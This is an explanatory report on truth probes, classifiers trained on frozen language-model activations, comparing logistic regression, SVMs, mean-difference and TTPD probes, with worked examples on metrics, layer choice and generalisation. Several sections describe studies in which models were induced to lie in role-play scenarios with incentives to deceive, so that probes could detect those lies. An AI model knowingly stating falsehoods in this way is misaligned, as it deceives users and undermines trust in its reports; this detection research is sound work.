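# Comparing logistic regression, support vector machines and deep networks as truthfulness probes on language model activations

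## What is a truth probe, and how is one judged?

A truthfulness probe, or truth probe, is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity. The language model is a large neural network, like the one behind ChatGPT, that predicts text one piece at a time. While processing the statement, it computes vectors of numbers called activations. The probe, a separate and much smaller program, takes an activation as input instead of the statement's words and outputs a score for "true".

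Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that representing whether the preceding text is true helps a language model predict what comes next. For example, a correction is likely to follow a sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth". If this is right, the truth value should be recoverable from the model's activations. They trained a classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, where it labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the language model. Later researchers have tried simpler classifiers on the same kind of input. Which classifier is best depends on what the probe is for and how one measures its success.

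### From a sentence to a verdict

A language model given the statement "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" first splits it into tokens, which are character sequences such as words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*), and "Krasnodar" may well be split in a similar way. The model converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result.

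Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. If $x_{l-1}$ holds the vectors that enter layer $l$, one per token, then $x_l = x_{l-1} + \text{(output of layer } l)$. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, but a probe usually takes its input from a layer well before the last. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and took the layer 12 vector for the statement's last token. In the Krasnodar statement, that token is the full stop.

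The probe reads the vector above the last token because each vector can draw only on its own token and the ones before it. The vector above "Krasnodar" is computed without "Russia", so it cannot hold the truth value of the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tested this choice with a method called patching. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true or false. Then they swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was over the statement's last word and the full stop. The activations over the full stop were cleaner, because those over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements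 ending in "China" together.

Each statement also needs a label. A geographical table lists Krasnodar in Russia, so the statement gets a 1 (a false one gets a 0, or −1 in some papers). Repeating this for thousands of statements produces a spreadsheet with 4,096 numbers and one label in each row, on which the classifier trains. The trained classifier gives a new statement a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.93 means "true" and 0.12 means "false".

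The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. If training could change them, a high score would show only that the network can learn to sort true from false, and would be weak evidence of what its activations held beforehand. Azaria and Mitchell add a practical reason, that fine-tuning a model for one task may make it worse at others. Freezing the weights also keeps the compute needed low. Bürger and colleagues computed activations for about 45,000 statements in under two hours on a single graphics card. Researchers can then train any number of classifiers on the same stored vectors, which makes a fair comparison possible.

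### The statements

Azaria and Mitchell built the True-False dataset largely from tables of facts, and much later work draws on it. The row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 statements that at least one of two human annotators questioned. Marks and Tegmark, and then Bürger and colleagues, assembled tidier datasets and added statements with more complicated grammar.

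| Source | Contents | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | True-False: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876), scientific facts (612) | 6,084 |
| Bürger and colleagues | Cities (1,496), scientific facts (561), inventors (406), Spanish translations (354), element symbols (186), animal classes (164) | 3,167 |
| Bürger and colleagues | The same six topics with "not" inserted | 3,167 |
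| Bürger and colleagues | Conjunctions ("both that … and that …") | 500 per topic |
| Bürger and colleagues | Disjunctions ("either that … or that …") | 500 per topic |
| Marks and Tegmark | Number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" | 1,980 of each |

Negated statements help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks how expected the text is. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the log probability that the model assigns to it, so a probe could do well on cities by tracking how expected the text is. On the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, since "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", and such a probe would fail. For the conjunctions, both teams drew each half to be true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, which makes the whole true half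 the time. If each half were true with probability 1/2, the whole would be true only a quarter of the time.

These sets have known weaknesses. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that random substitution produces absurd statements that a language model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and that a probe may learn little about freer text from fixed templates. Some newer datasets also have a third label. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) labels statements about invented entities "Neither" and reserves a separate part of the data for calibration.

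The split between training and test statements matters as much as their content. Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset has one true and one false statement for each city, and a random 80/20 split can separate them. When negations and conjunctions are added, the same fact appears in several wordings. A classifier with enough capacity (a wide enough range of labellings that it can fit) could memorise the pairing of Krasnodar with Russia from one wording and use it to label another correctly. The leak can also lower a score, if a probe has learned to label statements about Krasnodar as true and is then tested on the false one. In both cases the test measures memory for particular cities, and this affects the most flexible classifier most, so the comparison between classifiers is unreliable. All statements about one fact should therefore be on the same side of the split. Azaria and Mitchell went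 further and always tested on a topic absent from training.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of a probe's verdicts that match the labels. On a balanced set, guessing gets 50%. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many papers report AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is four out of six. Halving every score keeps the order, and therefore the AUROC, the same. But all six scores are then below 0.5, so the probe classifies every statement as false and accuracy falls to three out of six.

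This happens with real probes. In one test by Bürger and colleagues, the classifier's scores separated true and false city statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but it labelled about 200 false statements true because it had learned its threshold from other topics. Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's test on 245 sentences that a language model had written itself. With last-layer activations, accuracy was 64% and AUROC was 0.77. Choosing the threshold on held-out examples raised accuracy to 73%, and the chosen threshold averaged 0.89, well above 0.5. A high AUROC means that some good threshold exists, but finding it takes labelled examples from the new setting.

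Two other measures ask whether the scores deserve to be called probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The six original scores above give 0.15, and a probe that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the statements into bins by score and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the average stated probability with the share of statements that are in fact true:

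$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true in } B_m - \text{mean } p \text{ in } B_m\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.5, the example's ECE is about 0.07, although six statements are far too few for a meaningful estimate. ECE should never be the only metric, because on a balanced set a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect ECE of zero but can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

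### Choosing a layer

Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layer to mainly represent the next token and the early layers to mainly represent low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle of the network to the end. When Servedio and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2-7b, probes averaged 83% accuracy on layer 16 of 32 and 73% on the last layer.

Researchers commonly train a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the best held-out score. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, selects the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. That set has to be separate from the test set, because the best of 32 noisy layer scores is partly luck. Choosing the layer by a linear probe's score may also favour the linear probe when classifiers are compared.

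The other procedure needs no classifier. For each coordinate of the activation, one divides the between-class variance (how far apart the averages of the true and false statements lie) by the within-class variance (how much the statements scatter around their own average). If the averages are 3 and 1, the between-class variance is 1, and a within-class variance of 0.25 gives a ratio of 4. One then averages this ratio over all coordinates and selects the layer where the result is highest. Bürger and colleagues used this procedure to choose layer 12 for LLaMA3-8B, layer 13 for Mistral-7B and layer 16 for Gemma-7B. Because the ratio is computed for each coordinate separately, it can miss a separation that appears only when coordinates are combined.

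Neither procedure is reliable on a narrow set of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on plain city statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. This failure disappeared only in the middle layers, and a held-out score on plain statements would not reveal it. The variance ratio also peaked at different layers for different tasks, so Poulis and colleagues recommend probing every layer.

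### Falsehoods, errors and lies

A statement such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Peru" is false if it doesn't match the facts, whoever writes it. A model makes an error when it produces or endorses a false statement without meaning to mislead, whether from missing information or through an accident of word order. Azaria and Mitchell describe a case of the second kind, in which a model begins a sentence about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, and writes "located in the republic of". Morocco is a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence with "Morocco" and writes "Niger" instead. Lying requires knowledge that the statement is false, since Bürger and colleagues define it as "knowingly outputting false statements".

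A label from a geographical table records only whether a statement is true or false. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception and compliance from their notion of truth, such as when a user asks for a wrong answer and gets one. The label also doesn't show whether the model has learned the fact. Servedio and colleagues point out that a model may never have learned a true fact, in which case a probe's failure is evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge but little evidence of how the model represents truth.

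Studying lies takes extra steps. The LessWrong post *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* describes filtering scientific facts to keep statements whose answers the models know, then inducing the models to lie. Bürger and colleagues put a model through 52 role-playing scenarios, half of them with an incentive to lie, and one author sorted the 208 replies by hand, finding only 49 unambiguous lies. Their paper and Azaria and Mitchell's both have lying in the title, but both teams trained their probes on sentences they supplied for the model to read.

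### Three classifiers and two purposes

This report compares three families of classifier. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between true and false statements, and it can use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between activations, to make that boundary curved. An SVM returns a signed score relative to its boundary, so a further fitting step has to convert that score into a probability before one can calculate a Brier score or an ECE. A multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between activation and score. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, was the first multilayer probe for truth.

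People build truth probes for detection or for interpretation. A detector is meant to warn when a statement is false. It may use any signal in the activations, including one that merely accompanies falsehood, provided it keeps working on the text it will meet in use. In interpretation, researchers want to know what the language model itself represents, so it matters a great deal why the probe succeeds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model ever uses it. They add that an expressive probe may itself be computing the property from loosely related features, which researchers check for with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. This may not be a problem for detection, but it can invalidate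 a conclusion about what the model represents.

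## How does a linear probe find a direction for truth?

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation $x$, plus a constant:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b = w\cdot x + b$$

A positive score means "true". The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, it is a truth direction. The activations that score zero form a flat boundary at right angles to this direction. Changing the bias $b$ slides the boundary along the direction without turning it, so it can change the probe's accuracy but never its AUROC.

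Logistic regression, the mean-difference probe and the linear SVM all produce a score of this form. They differ in how they compute $w$, and especially in which training statements affect it.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training looks for the weights and bias that minimise

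$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot x_i + b)$$

The sum is the log loss. A true statement adds 0.01 to the loss if the probe gives it a 0.99 probability of being true, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident errors increase the loss most. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared weights and discourages large ones. Many software packages use $C = 1/\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

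At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

The weight vector is a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by the probe's error on it. If the probe assigns a true statement a probability of 0.99, that statement's activation is multiplied by 0.01. If it assigns 0.40, the activation is multiplied by 0.60, which is sixty times as much. Every statement influences the weight vector, but those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it influence it most.

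The penalty matters because activations have so many coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a flat boundary can fit any true/false labelling of up to 4,097 points, barring unusual alignments. Logistic regression could therefore separate the 1,496 city statements perfectly even if their labels were random. Without a penalty, there would also be no best weight vector, because doubling the weights of a probe that classifies every training statement correctly always lowers the loss.

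Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured the size of this effect. Their probe predicts whether an answer contains claims that a set of retrieved documents doesn't support. This property differs from truth, but the input is again the activations of a frozen language model. With 15,090 training answers and the default setting of $C = 1$, the AUROC reached 0.9995 on the training data for one model, but was 0.79–0.85 on test data across four models. Choosing $C$ by validation within the training data raised the test AUROC to 0.89–0.90. Keeping the default and reducing the activations to their 512 directions of greatest variance worked almost as well. Leaving a logistic regression untuned can therefore lower its test AUROC by as much as 0.1, more than many of the differences researchers report between classifiers.

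Rathmayr and colleagues also standardise each coordinate to a mean of zero and a variance of one before training. The penalty applies equally to all weights, so a coordinate that varies a lot needs only a small weight to affect the score and incurs little penalty. Standardising removes this advantage, and the resulting probe is still linear in the original activation.

### The mean-difference probe

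The mean-difference probe needs no optimisation. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation of the true training statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones, its direction is

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

All true statements influence this direction equally, as do all false ones. Moving a statement that lies far from the boundary changes the direction as much as moving one right next to it. The formula doesn't include a bias, so it has to be set separately. One simple choice is to put the boundary halfway between the two averages.

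Marks and Tegmark, who call this mass-mean probing, also use a version that corrects for how the activations scatter:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class average. It describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The formula is known as Fisher's linear discriminant. It is equivalent to rescaling the activation space until the scatter is equal in all directions, then taking the mean difference there. Every training statement influences the result, through the averages and through $\Sigma$. However, the correction requires estimating many values, since $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates. If there are fewer statements than coordinates, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so one has to approximate the inverse, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal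 of $\Sigma$.

Marks and Tegmark use the corrected version for held-out statements from the training dataset and the uncorrected version for every other dataset. The example below shows why.

### The linear support vector machine

A linear SVM looks for a boundary with a wide empty strip on either side. With labels $t_i$ of +1 for true and −1 for false, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

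The edges of the strip are at scores of +1 and −1, and the distance between them, the margin, is $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so smaller weights give a wider margin. The sum is the hinge loss, which penalizes statements that lie inside the strip or on the wrong side. A true statement with a score of 1.7 has a loss of 0, one with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. A large $C$ penalizes these violations more heavily and usually gives a narrower margin.

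The solution is again a sum over training statements, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i t_i x_i$, with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. But $\alpha_i$ is exactly zero for every statement that is on the correct side and outside the strip. The remaining statements, which are on the edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side, are the support vectors. Deleting all the others and training again gives the same boundary.

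In logistic regression, unlike in an SVM, an easy statement's influence shrinks but never reaches zero. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a flat boundary can separate the training data, logistic regression converges to the direction with the widest margin, which is also what an SVM looks for. This holds when the penalty is absent or very weak. On activations with thousands of coordinates, the two methods should often find similar directions, and a large difference between them is a reason to check whether both had the same preprocessing and equally well-tuned penalties.

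The usual way to turn an SVM's score into a probability is Platt scaling, named after John Platt, which fits a logistic curve to the scores:

$$p = \sigma(A\,s + B)$$

Platt scaling fits the two numbers $A$ and $B$ by minimising the log loss on statements that the SVM did not train on. Scores from the training statements would be misleading, because training pushes many of those statements to the edge of the strip. If the fit gives $A = 2$ and $B = -0.3$, a score of 1.2 becomes a probability of 0.89 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.48. The SVM classified the second statement as true, but its probability is now just below 0.5, so it is classified as false. As long as $A$ is positive, the statements keep their order, so Platt scaling doesn't change AUROC, but it can change accuracy, the Brier score and the ECE. The method works for any score. Bürger and colleagues did the equivalent for the mean-difference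 probe when they fitted a logistic regression to its one-dimensional scores to get a bias.

### An example with correlated noise

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. True statements scatter around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), so the class means differ by (2, 0). The scatter is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The second coordinate alone carries no information about truth, because its average is the same for both classes.

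The mean-difference direction is (2, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. With Gaussian scatter, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Here the gap is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the ratio is 2 and the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

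The corrected direction is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\-0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5.56\\-4.44\end{pmatrix}$$

The corrected probe subtracts the second coordinate because the noise there largely matches the noise in the first. For example, a true statement with noise of −1.5 in both coordinates lies at (−0.5, −1.5). Its mean-difference score is −1, so the mean-difference probe wrongly labels it false. Its corrected score is $5.56 \times (-0.5) + 4.44 \times 1.5$, or about 3.9, which is clearly on the true side. Across all statements, the ratio of gap to standard deviation rises to 3.33, and AUROC rises to 0.99.

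Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the corrected direction, on average, when both classes have Gaussian scatter with the same covariance. This is because, for any amount of noise in the scores, the log loss is lowest when the gap between the classes is widest, and the corrected direction has the widest gap for its noise. The same reasoning applies to the hinge loss, so a linear SVM with enough data and a weak penalty also approaches this direction.

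The correction depends on the correlation being the same at test time. If it vanishes, perhaps because the test statements have a different sentence template, subtracting the second coordinate only adds noise:

| Correlation at test time | Mean difference (AUROC) | Corrected direction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the model represents an irrelevant feature along another direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the irrelevant feature, which separates the classes better but moves the probe off the truth direction. The mean difference recovers the truth direction, provided the irrelevant feature varies independently of truth. If the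 feature is correlated with truth in the training data, the two class averages also differ in that feature, and the mean-difference probe includes that difference in its direction.

### How well do linear probes transfer?

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth direction learned from one kind of statement also works on other kinds, first with LLaMA-13B and later with three sizes of LLaMA-2. Other researchers had already trained linear probes for truth, but the claim that language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, meaning along a single direction, comes mainly from these tests.

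Alongside logistic regression and the mean difference they tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an unsupervised method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. CCS takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a city statement and its negation, without labels to show which is which. It searches for a linear probe that minimises, over all pairs,

$$\bigl(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

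The probabilities of two opposite statements should add up to one, and the left-hand term penalises departures from this. The right-hand term rules out the solution of assigning 0.5 to every statement. CCS uses no labels, so it can identify an axis but not which end of it means "true".

On held-out statements from the training dataset, the corrected mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression. Some probes also transferred very well to other datasets. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") were almost perfect on Spanish translations, which share neither topic nor wording with them. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did not classify true and false statements accurately, so the shared direction doesn't simply measure how expected the text is.

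However, a probe trained on city statements did poorly on negated city statements, and one trained on "larger than" statements did poorly on "smaller than" statements. In layer 12 of LLaMA-13B, the direction from false to true for city statements was roughly at right angles to the one for negated city statements. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite.

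In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark claimed that the mean-difference probe generalised better than the other methods. In the later version, they claim only that it generalises as well. They also made the task easier by subtracting each dataset's own average from its activations and using probes without a bias, which puts the boundary near the middle of a balanced dataset. They did this because they found that many training sets did not determine a good bias. A detector that receives one statement at a time has no dataset average to subtract.

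Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for the mixed results. The model might have no truth direction, only narrower features such as the association between a city and its country. It might have separate truth directions for different types of statement. Or it might have one truth direction together with other features whose correlation with truth changes from one dataset to the next. They favoured the last explanation, partly because of experiments in which they changed the model's activations. It also fits the transfer results, since a single narrow feature would be unlikely to correlate with truth in both arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary. But the evidence did not establish how many truth directions there are.

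### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues proposed a specific answer. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true whatever the polarity. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true affirmative statements lie ahead of false ones, but among negated statements the order is reversed. Written out, the four cases are:

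| Statement | Example | Activation minus the dataset average |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | Krasnodar is in Russia | $t_G + t_P$ |
| False, affirmative | Krasnodar is in Peru | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| True, negated | Krasnodar is not in Peru | $t_G - t_P$ |
| False, negated | Krasnodar is not in Russia | $-t_G + t_P$ |

A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. True and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. How well the probe separates them depends on the product of these two vectors:

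$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the product is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, the directions are at right angles and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers. Marks and Tegmark found all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow the same pattern, with backwards rankings in layers 4 to 10 that disappear in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest one possible reason. Early layers may represent something like a close association between the city and the country, which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in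 negated ones. A more abstract representation of truth may then become prominent in later layers.

Bürger and colleagues estimate $t_G$ and $t_P$ by minimising the squared distance between the actual activations and the approximation, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset. They then test the vectors on topics left out of the estimate. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as expected from the equation.

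They also looked for further directions. After subtracting each dataset's average, they averaged the true and the false statements separately, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. Two directions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance and matched $t_G$ and $t_P$ almost exactly. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not produce a third significant direction. In the original activations, the same two directions account for only about 10% of the variance, so most variation between statements is unrelated to truth.

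The two-direction model is an approximation. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false city statements, but the direction it found did not transfer to other topics. Individual topics apparently have their own features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on one topic will use them. This is why the training data should be balanced across topics. Number comparisons departed from the two-direction model in another way. True and false comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, as if the language model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated.

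### TTPD step by step

Bürger and colleagues built a probe on this model and called it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Training has four steps:

1. Estimate $t_G$ by least squares from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements, and keep its direction $p$.
3. Project every training activation onto $t_G$ and $p$, which reduces 4,096 numbers to two.
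4. Train a second logistic regression on these two numbers to predict truth.

The polarity direction $p$ is different from $t_P$, which TTPD doesn't use. TTPD includes $p$ because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along $t_G$, and the projection onto $p$ lets the final step adjust for this. The result is still a linear probe, since its score is a weighted sum of two projections plus a constant. But the final step fits only three numbers, while an ordinary logistic regression on the full activations fits 4,097.

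The table gives accuracies in per cent for LLaMA3-8B, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs. All classifiers were trained on simple affirmative and negated statements. The role-playing replies are the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous truthful replies from the scenarios.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Mean difference | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 6.4 |
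| Role-playing replies | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 79 ± 8 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 73 ± 12 |
| "Larger than" | 98 ± 1 | 90 ± 15 | not reported | not reported |
| "Smaller than" | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 11 | not reported | not reported |

Logistic regression is as good as TTPD on new topics with familiar sentence forms. TTPD does better on less familiar text, where logistic regression also varies much more from one training run to the next. TTPD was also better on conjunctions and disjunctions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a similar difference in stability for another model, Gemma-2-9B. On fourteen unseen datasets, TTPD's accuracy levelled off from layer 21 onwards, while logistic regression's fluctuated from layer to layer.

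Logistic regression's errors on the role-playing replies were mostly missed lies. It recognised 57% of the unambiguous lies, while TTPD recognised 91%. The problem was mainly its direction, which separated lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of only about 0.86. Separation along $t_G$ was essentially perfect, and TTPD's few errors came from a badly placed threshold. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression does worse because it learns the direction and bias at the same time. The example with correlated noise suggests that it may also be correcting for correlations in the training statements that don't hold in the role-playing conversations.

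The probes might also detect the incentive to lie instead of the lie. To check this, Bürger and colleagues tested them on replies in which the model had an incentive to lie but was honest. TTPD classified 82% of these correctly, logistic regression 62%, and the mean difference all of them. There were only six such replies, so this is weak evidence.

### How much does TTPD add?

The plain mean difference does nearly as well as TTPD in these tests because both methods find the same truth direction on balanced data. If every dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones, the least-squares estimate of $t_G$ is half the difference between the average true and average false activations. TTPD then adds only the adjustment for polarity. Most of its advantage over logistic regression therefore seems to come from using a mean difference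 on balanced data, which doesn't require the two-direction model.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) left TTPD out of its main comparison for similar reasons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, TTPD's scores and calibration curve looked much like those of the mean-difference probe. The paper also found that the affirmative and general directions are more alike in more capable models. If so, both $t_P$ and the choice between these probes matter less in stronger models.

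The name TTPD refers to more than one probe. Bürger and colleagues estimate the truth direction by predicting the activations from the labels, whereas *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the labels from the activations. Least-squares prediction of a two-valued label gives the covariance-corrected direction, so the *Trilemma* version should behave more like logistic regression, including when correlations change.

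Using a mean difference doesn't help if the training data are too narrow. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regression and mean-difference probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Logistic regression reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and 54% on eight other datasets. The mean-difference probe fell from 77% to 51%, barely better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets instead, accuracy on unseen tasks rose to about 70%. In these experiments, the variety of the training data affected accuracy much more than the choice between the two linear probes.

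TTPD also leaves the information along $t_P$ unused. A high value along $t_P$ means "true" for an affirmative statement and "false" for a negated one, so a classifier has to combine the value with the statement's polarity. A classifier with a curved boundary can do this, which no weighted sum can. Bürger and colleagues note that in Gemma-7B, using $t_P$ as well as $t_G$ would allow much higher accuracy.

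## What do a kernel or hidden layers let a probe compute?

A linear probe gives each feature a fixed weight, so one feature can't change how another affects the output. A probe needs this kind of interaction to use the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, because whether a high value along it indicates truth or falsehood depends on the statement's polarity. Kernels and hidden layers both let a probe combine features this way.

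### Four points that no line separates

The smallest example has two coordinates. Let $v$ be a statement's polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Let $u$ be its truth value (also ±1) times its polarity, so $u$ behaves like a position along $t_P$.

| Statement | Example | $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | Krasnodar is in Russia | (1, 1) |
| True, negated | Krasnodar is not in Peru | (−1, −1) |
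| False, affirmative | Krasnodar is in Peru | (−1, 1) |
| False, negated | Krasnodar is not in Russia | (1, −1) |

The true statements are at opposite corners of a square, and the false ones are at the other two corners. Suppose a linear probe with the score $w_1u + w_2v + b$ classified all four correctly. Both true statements would have positive scores:

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$$

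Adding these gives $2b > 0$. Both false statements would have negative scores:

$$-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$$

Adding these gives $2b < 0$, which contradicts the first result, so no such probe exists.

A line can get three of the four points right, for example by labelling a point true only if $u + v$ is greater than 1. But the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights. The mean-difference probe has no direction, since both class averages are (0, 0). Logistic regression sets its weights to zero and gives every statement a probability of 0.5.

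The product $uv$ is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. If the language model had already computed this product and stored it as a third coordinate of the activation, a linear probe could use that coordinate alone. The general truth direction $t_G$ is a direction along which a model stores this product. The example leaves $t_G$ out, so it describes activations in which that direction is missing or too weak to use.

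Some real activations come close to this. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements is opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate along a common direction. A curved boundary should therefore help a probe more in the smaller model, provided that the activations also encode which kind of comparison the statement makes.

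### Support vector machines with a kernel

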